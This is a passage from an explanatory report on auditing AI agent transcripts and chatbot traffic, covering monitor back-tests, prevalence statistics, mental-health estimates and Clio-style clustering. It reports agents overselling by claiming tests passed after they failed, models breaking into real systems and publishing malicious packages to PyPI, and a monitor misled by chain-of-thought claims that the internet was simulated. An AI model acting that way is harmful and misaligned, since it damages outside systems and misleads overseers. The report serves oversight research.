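Splitting a transcript also hides anything that only shows when two parts are read together. In a case of overselling, for example, a test may fail at step 300 and the agent may claim at step 900 that everything passed. The same goes for the access token that OpenAI's long-running model broke into two fragments. The refusal scanner doesn't split transcripts or stop at the first refusal, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. Overlapping the parts only helps if the pieces of evidence are close together.

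The usual alternative is to summarise in layers. One model summarises each part or transcript, and another reads the summaries. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes how Docent does this. The auditor's coding assistant writes a short program that alternates between database queries, which select and group records, and "reading steps", in which a model reads the results. In one example, a query picks 100 transcripts and a small model writes a sentence or two about any mistakes in each. Another query gathers these notes, and a larger model sorts them into five to ten categories. The auditor can inspect, change and rerun each step, and can upload human labels to measure how well the reading steps perform. Mohl and colleagues report that researchers running a public leaderboard covering 21,730 AI agent runs used Docent to find that one of their agents had access to leaked data.

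In that example, the larger model never receives a transcript, so if the small model leaves a mistake out of its note, no later step can restore it. The small model also selects what to mention before anyone has compared the parts, so it may omit a routine failed test that makes a later claim false. Transluce also warns that a model asked how two transcripts differ is likely to report a difference even if no valid one exists. It is safer to have the model measure each transcript separately and compare the numbers afterwards.

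For serious behaviour, it makes sense to have each summary list the facts that later steps may need (instructions, errors, credentials, systems contacted, claims of success) with their message numbers, and to let the final scanner reopen the original text. The auditor can test this setup by planting the two halves of a known violation far apart in a clean transcript.

Even specialists have to accept imperfect analysis and incomplete data. When METR (2026) investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it had over a thousand extremely long transcripts to analyse. It reports that it had to delegate much of the work to "often-unreliable AI agents" and that its data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

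### Back-testing on known incidents

Back-testing means running a scanner on transcripts of incidents the auditor already knows about. It tests the scanner on real, serious cases, which an ordinary reference set rarely contains.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a test of its offline monitor, which scans records after the event. The test covered three of the four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. A prompted Claude Opus 4.8 first reviews the activity, and a filter then checks what it flags. Anthropic designed the monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions like these break-ins.

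In the first incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. The model's chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In one step, the model wrote that a check against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but in the next it was again fairly confident that the internet was a simulation. The monitor relied on this description and classified the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%.

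In the second incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In its reasoning, the model openly described the website and its users as real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions during the attack, so Anthropic counts this incident as caught.

The third incident involved an internal research model that broke into outside systems, believing that it was on a complete copy of the internet. It eventually realised that the systems were real, and stopped. The monitor caught it too, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and described it. The monitor flagged none of the user messages, tool calls or tool results. Anthropic suggests that the actions alone may not have made it clear that anyone was harmed.

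Removing the chain of thought therefore doesn't work in every case. It would have exposed the Mythos 5 incident but probably hidden the internal model's incident. It is better to scan each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and keep any flag that either scan raises. This roughly doubles the cost of scanning and adds false alarms. Testing only on incident transcripts can't measure how many, because the scan without the reasoning might also flag half the actions in a legitimate security exercise.

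In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, without the earlier reasoning, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. This suggests a third approach, in which a scanner could classify each tool result in the same way and compare its answers with what the agent wrote at the time. Anthropic used the method to study the model and did not test it as a monitor. A scanner that reads results one at a time would also again miss evidence spread across several steps.

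A model also describes its own conduct in progress reports, code comments and closing messages, and any of these can mislead a scanner in the same way as the chain of thought. The overselling definition deals with this by having the scanner first list the agent's claims and then look for evidence of each one in the tool results. Anthropic has started running an additional classifier on its internal use of the models, with instructions aimed at incidents like these, and says it will make the offline monitor harder to sway.

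### Reading a back-test critically

Three incidents make a very small test. A scanner that catches only 37% of such incidents would still catch all three about one time in twenty. These incidents had also already been discovered, so they may be easier to detect than the rest.

The result also depends on what counts as a catch. The Mythos 5 transcript contains about 1,880 actions, so flagging 1% of them would produce about 19 flags. Some companies would send a transcript to a human reviewer after a single flag. A back-test should therefore specify how many flags trigger human review, and apply the same rule to ordinary transcripts.

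Catching a known incident is sometimes weak evidence that a classifier works. Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, but probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. If so, they would also stop harmless exercises. When Anthropic scored the models' actions without the instructions, the classifiers still flagged over 40% of turns in each transcript, which is stronger evidence. Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour, but it built them in response to these incidents, so the incidents are not an independent test.

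OpenAI similarly states in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as unsafe, and the company says the alarm would have come more than a day before the breach. The models were running in a test environment without those safeguards. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the compromise had ended.

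The report's introduction credits the security company CrowdStrike with helping to validate "key findings", and METR and Redwood Research with an outside assessment of how the models behaved. It does not credit any of them with rerunning the production safeguards on the transcripts, so for now the claim depends on OpenAI's own account. An outside check would need the transcripts, the exact version of the safeguards, the rule for raising an alarm, and a sample of ordinary test runs to measure that rule's false alarm rate.

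An earlier alarm might not have stopped the attack either. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing its research network. Staff traced the activity to a security evaluation in which agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

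## Estimating how common a behaviour is

A scanner's flags alone can't show how common a rare behaviour is, because most of them may be false alarms. Someone has to read some transcripts to turn the flags into a believable estimate, and its reliability depends heavily on how the auditor picks those transcripts.

### Counting cases in a random sample

The simplest method uses no scanner. The auditor draws transcripts at random from the whole archive, reads them all and counts the cases. If 12 out of 1,000 show the behaviour, the estimate is 1.2%. Another thousand would have given a slightly different count, so the auditor should report a range as well. With $\hat p$ for the share found and $n$ for the number read, the textbook 95% confidence interval is

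$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

which here runs from 0.5% to 1.9%. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true prevalence. The formula works badly when there are few cases, and with none it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, a common replacement, copes better with small counts and gives 0.7% to 2.1% here.

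A sample of 1,000 transcripts estimates prevalence almost as precisely in an archive of a billion as in an archive of a million. Precision depends much more on the number of cases found than on the size of the archive. For a rare behaviour, the margin of error is roughly $2/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, where $k$ is the number of cases. A margin of 20% therefore requires about 100 cases, which means reading about 100,000 transcripts if the prevalence is 1 in 1,000.

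A sample with no cases still gives an upper limit on how common a behaviour is. If the prevalence is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ random transcripts is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$ (the rule of three). An auditor who finds nothing in 3,000 transcripts has a 95% upper bound of about 0.1%, which would still allow 100,000 cases in an archive of 100 million. The bound assumes that the readers recognise every case. If they miss half, it doubles to 0.2%.

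These formulas treat transcripts as independent, but transcripts from the same account tend to be similar. If 3,000 transcripts come from 400 accounts, the true margin is probably wider than the formula suggests. The auditor can allow for this by resampling whole accounts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, resamples scientific papers in the same way. It draws 82 papers with replacement 10,000 times, recalculates the result each time and reports the range containing the middle 95% of results.

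### Correcting the flag rate for scanner error

Few auditors can read 100,000 transcripts, so they usually start from a scanner's flag rate and correct it. The correction needs the scanner's recall and its specificity, which is the share of clean transcripts it leaves unflagged. Write $p$ for prevalence, $r$ for recall, $s$ for specificity and $q$ for the flag rate. Flags come from true cases that the scanner catches and from clean transcripts that it flags by mistake:

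$$q = rp + (1-s)(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade text. Suppose a scanner with 80% recall flags 1.2% of transcripts. For every 100,000 transcripts, the formula gives these results for two values of specificity:

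| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| False flags | 997 | 496 |
| True flags | 203 | 704 |
| True cases, including missed ones | 253 | 881 |
| Prevalence | 0.25% | 0.88% |

A difference of half a percentage point in specificity changes the estimate by a factor of 3.5. Recall matters much less here. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the first estimate would rise only from 0.25% to 0.34%.

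An ordinary validation can't measure specificity this precisely. Suppose the scanner wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 clean transcripts. Its estimated specificity is 99%, but the 95% interval runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The formula gives a prevalence of about 0.9% at the top of that range and a negative number at the bottom. Measuring the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 clean transcripts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval for the corrected estimate and a method for dividing the labelling work to narrow that interval.

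Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to check whether items that other models recommended were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, MovieLens, the specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The peer-review study had a model judge whether pairs of reviewers' points were similar, and the model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. Any flag rate below 3.2% would therefore give a negative result, which the study sets to zero. But with so few errors, the real cut-off could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. An auditor who reports zero should also report the upper end of the interval, since the data may be compatible with many cases.

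The correction also fails when the scanner flags nothing, because no formula can recover a prevalence from zero flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a model reviewing customer-transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and raised no flags at all in one part of the study. The paper also calculates that a flag rate of 10% would imply that 29% to 56% of turns were defective, depending on the assumed recall and specificity. It presents this range only as an order of magnitude, because recall was measured over kinds of defect and the flag rate over turns in a conversation.

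A scanner that is only slightly better than chance also makes the estimate unreliable. If it flags 30% of true cases and 20% of clean transcripts, the formula divides by the difference between those rates, 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of ten points in the prevalence estimate.

Even a well-measured correction can become wrong when the traffic changes. A scanner for talk of self-harm might have a specificity of 99.9% on coding questions and 97% on conversations with nurses, so its overall specificity would fall if a hospital chain became a customer.

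Sometimes an uncorrected flag rate is close to the true rate because false positives and false negatives partly cancel. In the catalogue study, the model made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which shifted the rate by only four percentage points. That is accurate enough for estimating the overall rate, but the individual labels are less reliable than the total suggests. The errors are unlikely to cancel when a behaviour is rare, because false positives then usually far outnumber false negatives.

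### Reading flagged and unflagged transcripts separately

An auditor who can read transcripts from the archive itself doesn't need to know the specificity in advance. It is usually better to read a random sample of the flagged transcripts and another of the unflagged ones, then scale up each result. Suppose a scanner flags 10,000 of 1 million transcripts:

| | Transcripts | Read | True cases found | Estimated cases |
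|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 300 (60%) | 6,000 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 2 (0.1%) | 990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 302 | 6,990 |

The estimate is about 7,000 cases, or 0.7% of transcripts. The scanner caught about 6,000 of them, so its recall is about 86%.

The two cases in the unflagged sample make that recall figure very uncertain, because each stands for 495 cases that nobody has read. The 95% interval for 2 in 2,000 is about 0.012% to 0.36%, or about 120 to 3,570 missed cases, so recall could be anywhere from about 63% to 98%. The flagged sample gives a narrower range for the number of true flags, about 5,600 to 6,400. Reporting "recall 86%" without a range would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

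Reading four times as many unflagged transcripts would narrow the range for recall, to about 75% to 93% if 8 of 8,000 turned out to be true cases. Sampling the near misses, which the scanner scored just below its threshold, only helps with cases that are likely to be among them, so it may not reduce the reading needed. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged transcripts are near misses, and the auditor reads 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 940,000. If the auditor finds no cases in the second sample, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of that group could still be cases, or about 2,800 missed cases.

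Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the unflagged sample. If they wrongly label one clean transcript in a thousand as a case, they will find about two false cases in 2,000 transcripts even if the scanner has missed nothing. At least one other person should check every case found in this sample, which takes little time because there are so few.

Splitting the sample still takes far fewer labels to estimate overall prevalence than reading transcripts at random. With 2,500 labels, it gives a margin of about ±0.14 percentage points, and a simple random sample would need about 13,000 labels to match that. The 500 and 2,000 split is also close to the best way to divide 2,500 labels for this estimate. Using most of them on flagged transcripts would find many more cases but give a worse estimate.

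### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a general way to combine a scanner's labels for everything with human labels for a small sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the machine-learning system works. For an average, the estimator is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i)$$

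where $m$ is the machine's label, $h$ is the human's, $N$ is the number of transcripts in the archive and $n$ is the number that people labelled. The first part is the scanner's average over the whole archive. The second is its average error in the human-labelled sample, which has to be a random sample of the same traffic.

Suppose people label 10,000 transcripts chosen at random from the same archive, where the scanner flags 1.00% of transcripts. The sample happens to contain 110 flagged transcripts, of which 66 are true cases, and 10 more cases among the unflagged ones. The human labels alone give 76 cases, or 0.76%. This is probably too high, because the scanner flags 1.10% of the sample but only 1.00% of the archive. Prediction-powered inference starts with the scanner's 1.00% and adds its average error in the sample, which is the human rate minus the scanner's rate, or 0.76% − 1.10%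 = −0.34 percentage points. The estimate is then 0.66%, and the margin of error shrinks from ±0.17 to ±0.14 percentage points.

This is a modest gain for a scanner with 60% precision. With a worse scanner, the estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. *PPI++* therefore weights the scanner's contribution by how useful it is. In the notation of *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate is the human rate plus $\lambda$ times the difference between the scanner's flag rates in the archive and in the sample. A $\lambda$ of 0 ignores the scanner, and a $\lambda$ of 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best value is about 0.6, so the estimate is 0.76% − 0.6 × 0.10% = 0.70%, with a margin of ±0.12 points.

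For a yes-or-no scanner, this gives the same answer as scaling up the flagged and unflagged parts of the sample separately. The general form is more useful when the scanner gives a score instead of a flag, or when the auditor wants an average, such as the number of files an agent deletes per run.

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, an auditor can measure a scanner's recall and specificity once and reuse them for several models' logs, provided that the scanner's error rates are the same on each. Prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for each set of logs, but it is the safer choice wherever people are allowed to read the logs.

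### Messages, conversations, users and weeks

A prevalence is a share of something, and the choice of unit can change the headline figure by a factor of ten or more. Imagine a service on which 20 people each have one conversation in a week that shows signs of a crisis, with three worrying messages in each:

| Unit | Affected | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 60 | 400,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversation | 20 | 50,000 | 0.04% |
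| User, over one week | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

All three shares are correct. The share of users is the natural one for estimating how many people may need help, and the share of conversations for planning how many reviewers to hire. The share of messages suits questions about the model's replies, such as how often it gives dangerous advice.

The share of users affected also depends on the length of the period. Suppose the service has 16,000 different users over four weeks. If the same 20 people are in crisis every week, the monthly figure is 0.125%, but if 20 new people are affected each week, it is 0.5%. A weekly figure can't distinguish these cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that less than 2% of teenage users spend over three straight hours with the chatbot. It doesn't specify whether that means on a given day or at any time in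 a longer period, which could make a large difference.

The unit also affects what a scanner can detect. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Labels for single messages may miss this drift, because each message can look acceptable. To count such users, the auditor would have to label each person's whole history, which takes more work and intrudes further on privacy.

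Sampling can change the unit of analysis without anyone saying so. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* compares two OpenAI series on what people use ChatGPT for, both produced with the same classifier prompts. A 2025 paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, so a long conversation counted no more than a short one. OpenAI's newer series samples a million messages a month, which gives long conversations more weight. In the paper, requests for information rose from 14% to 24% of use in the year after July 2024. In the newer series, they rose only from 16.7% to 18.3% by June 2025. The difference in units may explain part of the gap, but the populations and the averaging may also differ, and OpenAI has not published an explanation.

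### OpenAI's figures on mental-health distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress among ChatGPT users. OpenAI had written detailed guides to the signs of each and had outside clinicians review its definitions. It then estimated how often the signs appeared in real traffic:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
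|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Applied to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time, these shares come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

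The 0.15% figure for users covers only explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal ideation. The share of users who show any sign of suicidal thinking is therefore probably higher.

OpenAI calls the numbers its best current estimates and warns that small changes in measurement could alter them substantially. It doesn't give a sample size, a confidence interval, or the recall and specificity of its detection system. In a footnote, it explains that useful recall means tolerating some false positives, but it doesn't say whether it removed them from the estimates.

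Suppose the 0.07% is an uncorrected flag rate and recall is 80%. The true share then depends on the specificity, which only OpenAI could report. By the Rogan–Gladen formula, the true share would be about 0.075%, or 600,000 people, if specificity were 99.99%. It would be 0.025%, or 200,000 people, at 99.95%, and zero at 99.93%.

Counting users instead of messages can also magnify the effect of false positives. Suppose the system wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a typical user sends 50 messages a week. These errors would account for a tenth of the 0.01% figure for messages. But if one flagged message were enough to count a user, they would wrongly flag about 0.05% of users, which is most of the 0.07% figure for users. OpenAI may well require stronger evidence before it counts someone, but it has not published its rule.

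Outside critics have mostly raised different concerns. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that the 0.07% figure does not separate psychosis from delusions associated with AI use, so it cannot be used as a count of what the press calls "AI psychosis". The figure also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's symptoms. A person who was already ill and received a sensible reply would count the same as one whose delusion the chatbot had encouraged.

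Mental-health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. They argued that people prone to delusional thinking are especially vulnerable and could make up 5% to 15% of the population. That range estimates how many people might be susceptible, so the share showing signs in a given week could be much smaller.

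In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes a more general warning from Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI did present its estimates alongside a claimed reduction of 65% to 80% in unsatisfactory responses. But it also volunteered that over a million people a week discuss possible suicide plans with its product, which a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to do. The missing error rates seem a more serious problem than the choice to publish.

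Other researchers have already misused OpenAI's figures. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found a prevalence of 0.013% in the hospital records of patients diagnosed with psychosis, and described it as converging with OpenAI's numbers. The closest OpenAI figure, 0.01%, is a share of messages, so the similarity means very little. *AI in Psychotherapy* multiplies OpenAI's message shares by 2.4 billion messages and reports 2.4 million with signs of psychosis or mania and 12 million with signs of suicidal thinking. The correct products are 240,000 and 1.2 million.

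*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses the 0.15% to help estimate incidents across all the main chatbots. This assumes that other companies' users behave like OpenAI's. The paper acknowledges that the assumption has become riskier as OpenAI's share of users has fallen from around 80% to around 60%, because more of the total now depends on it.

The October 2025 figures appear to be OpenAI's latest estimates of this kind. A year later, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that newer models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Such tests measure how a model responds in difficult conversations, so they can't show how many people have them.

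### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Anthropic published more of its method in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They called this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user truly values or does next. For beliefs, the "severe" grade covers conversations in which the AI confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information.

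The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from consumer traffic on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025 and used two models to assess them, with no person reading the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out the clearly irrelevant ones and kept 110,233, or 7.35%. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of disempowerment potential and four related conditions, such as the user's vulnerability.

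Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140, and severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. Because the sample is so large, the Wilson interval around the 0.076% is only about ±0.004 percentage points, but it accounts only for sampling error. If Opus wrongly called 1% of the screened conversations severe, there would be about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the 1,140 reported.

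The study's validation is too small to rule this out. One person graded 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched the human grade exactly in 74% of them and came within one grade in 96%. The 96% figure counts a confusion between "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, but the headline result depends on that distinction. A scanner with a 1% false-positive rate would also have about a 60% chance of making no mistakes on 50 clean conversations.

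The screening stage, by contrast, lowers the estimate. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, the screener discarded 11.7% of those that Opus graded as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Correcting for that loss would raise the estimate from 0.076% to about 0.086%. The loss could be larger in ordinary traffic, because the screener kept only 7% of ordinary conversations, compared with about 22% of the rated ones. But false alarms at the grading stage could have a much larger effect.

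The severe cases are unlikely to be nearly all false. The study's summaries of similar conversations describe an AI repeatedly confirming stories of surveillance and persecution, often with words such as "CONFIRMED". But a model wrote those summaries too, and Sharma and colleagues found that such summaries sometimes misrepresented the transcripts. They caution against treating their results as highly precise estimates.

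The researchers already had a person grade some of the rated conversations, so they could run a larger check without reading private traffic. They could have someone read 500 conversations that Opus rated severe. If only 300 were actually severe and the same proportion held for ordinary traffic, the headline rate would fall to about 0.046%.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have acted on a false belief, and in 0.018%, a user appeared to regret a message that the AI had written. The researchers describe these figures as probable lower bounds because many users never return to report what happened. That description is right only if false alarms are rare, and the researchers had tested these classifiers on just a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have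 produced many obvious ones in a large scan. But many false alarms could go unnoticed among hundreds of detections unless a person reads them.

The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A chatbot with fewer programmers among its users would probably have a higher rate, even if it responded in the same way. The paper's illustration that 100 million daily conversations would include about 76,000 severe cases assumes a similar model and mix of users.

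OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania is not comparable to Anthropic's 0.076%. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, regardless of how ChatGPT responded, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs. If Claude users averaged five conversations that week and every severe case involved a different person, Anthropic's figure would be 0.38% of users.

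## Grouping conversations to find what nobody asked about

OpenAI and Anthropic could estimate how often users showed signs of psychosis or came away with distorted beliefs because each had first defined what it was looking for. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can start by grouping similar conversations. Most current tools for this follow Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in December 2024. They acknowledge that others had already built similar systems for other kinds of text.

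### How Clio works

Clio first extracts attributes, called facets, from each conversation. A program can count some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, such as what the user wanted overall, a small model reads the conversation and answers in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. In an example from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, a user asked in broken English about the load on a graphics processor while they were training a language model. The model summarized this as a request for help reducing that load.

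A second model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that works like a position on a map. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions, even if the original conversations were in different languages.

Clio then clusters the conversations with a standard algorithm called k-means. It starts with a chosen number of centres, *k*, and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. K-means puts every conversation in a group, even if it fits none of them well. Suppose the map has only two dimensions, with 100 conversations about recipes at (1, 1), 100 about tax at (9, 9), and one about poisoning a meal at (3, 3). The poisoning conversation joins the recipe group and moves its centre only to (1.02, 1.02).

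Anthropic adjusts the number of clusters, *k*, to the size of the dataset, and may use many thousands. It keeps the exact values secret because they would help an attacker work out how much coordinated activity could pass without forming its own cluster.

To name a cluster, a larger model reads 50 random summaries from inside it and the 50 closest summaries from outside it. The model then writes a short title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. A model proposes broader categories for about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time, merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to a category and renames each category to fit its contents. In the published example, the question about the graphics processor ends up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". That label is too broad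 to be much use to an auditor, who has to work down to the smaller clusters.

Before analysts see the results of an ordinary run, Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Another model rates the remaining descriptions for privacy and removes any that seem to identify a person or small group. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the first summaries.

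### What the tests measured

To test Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It placed 84% correctly in a similar set covering 18 harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlapping topics and to the model's tendency to avoid writing or handling such material.

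These scores are weaker evidence that Clio can discover topics than they seem. Clio formed its small clusters freely, but the testers then gave it the list of correct topics and had it sort the clusters into them. The 94% shows that the clusters were clean enough to sort, but not whether Clio would have come up with the topics itself. Without the list, it put many questions about geopolitics into a category that also covered troubleshooting technology. The topics were also large, averaging almost 1,000 conversations each. An auditor looking for unknown harms cares more about a topic that appears once in 100,000 conversations. The auditor could test whether Clio finds rare topics by planting 10, 50 and then 250 artificial conversations on an odd subject in a large sample, to see how many it takes before Clio names a cluster after that subject.

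Anthropic's staff also read 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones.

To test how well the process protects privacy, Anthropic had a model check 5,000 conversations for private information at each stage. The model found it in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The model had scored 98% on a test set in which staff and models had inserted invented private details, but later research found a serious gap in what it detects.

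### From spam networks to outside research

Besides the ring of accounts generating search-engine keywords, Clio found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of these networks varied their wording enough to evade exact-text matching. In each case, authorised staff reviewed the suspicious cluster and investigated before Anthropic removed any accounts.

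Clio can also show where an existing scanner makes mistakes. Anthropic had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average score with the share that its safety classifiers flagged. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison can't reveal a harm that both the scoring model and the classifiers miss.

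Anthropic ran Clio on more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people use Claude for, according to *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft built a similar system for health conversations with its Copilot assistant. In 2026, Anthropic renamed its tool Anthropic Insights and let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. The multiple-choice answers were easy to count, so only the open-ended ones were clustered.

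The Stanford group reported that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The Oxford group's early results linked users' feelings to Claude's behaviour. For example, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warmer. But Claude judged both from the same transcript, so part of the link could come from how Claude reads conversations.

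Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes such problems. Anthropic's published accuracy figures cover only conversation topics, so they do not support judgements about feelings or the model's conduct. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation without offering a "nothing" option, it will find faults in ordinary conversations too. The instructions for naming clusters also slightly favour names that describe harm, so a conversation in which the model merely agreed with a user may end up in a cluster labelled "uncritical sycophancy".

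The privacy rules barred the researchers from reading the conversations, so they could not catch these errors that way. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic withheld all results for one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had skewed them.

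### Sorting into fixed categories

The main alternative is to choose the categories first and have a model assign each message to one. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) did this in *How People Use ChatGPT* for about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software first removed personal details, and then five classifiers labelled the messages, choosing from as many as 333 labels. OpenAI published only results that covered at least 100 users. According to Harvard, nobody on the research team saw the content of any message.

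Three topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made up nearly 80% of conversations. National Review reports that writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and that about two-thirds of all writing messages were requests for ChatGPT to change the user's own text. It also reports that about 10% of all messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, and only 4.2% concerned computer programming.

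Clio's sample of Claude conversations was very different, with web and mobile app development alone making up over 10%. Claude attracts more programmers, but the two studies also defined their categories differently, so the gap does not show how much the users differ.

| What the auditor wants to find | Fixed categories | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| The share of use in a known category | Suitable, once people have checked the labels | Unreliable, because the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary |
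| Change from month to month | Suitable, if the classifier stays the same | Unreliable, because each run forms different clusters |
| A common use that nobody expected | Hidden inside an existing category | Visible, if it forms its own cluster |
| One serious case | Visible only if a category fits it | Almost certainly hidden |

The ring of accounts asking for search-engine keywords shows the weakness of fixed categories. A classifier like OpenAI's would probably have correctly counted those requests as writing, giving nobody a reason to look further. Clustering can miss requests too, because it assigns each conversation to a single group. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, so a long homework session containing one alarming request may be grouped with homework.

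Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and clusters to see what each category contains. An auditor can also start with clusters, then build a scanner for anything worrying that they reveal.

### What a minimum group size hides

Suppose a million people use a service in a month, and 40 of them ask how to read a partner's private messages without getting caught. The company publishes only groups of at least 1,000 users.

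If the 40 form their own cluster, the company drops the cluster and the behaviour doesn't appear in the results. A threshold of 25 would reveal the behaviour, but might also reveal a group of 25 people who share a rare illness and a home town.

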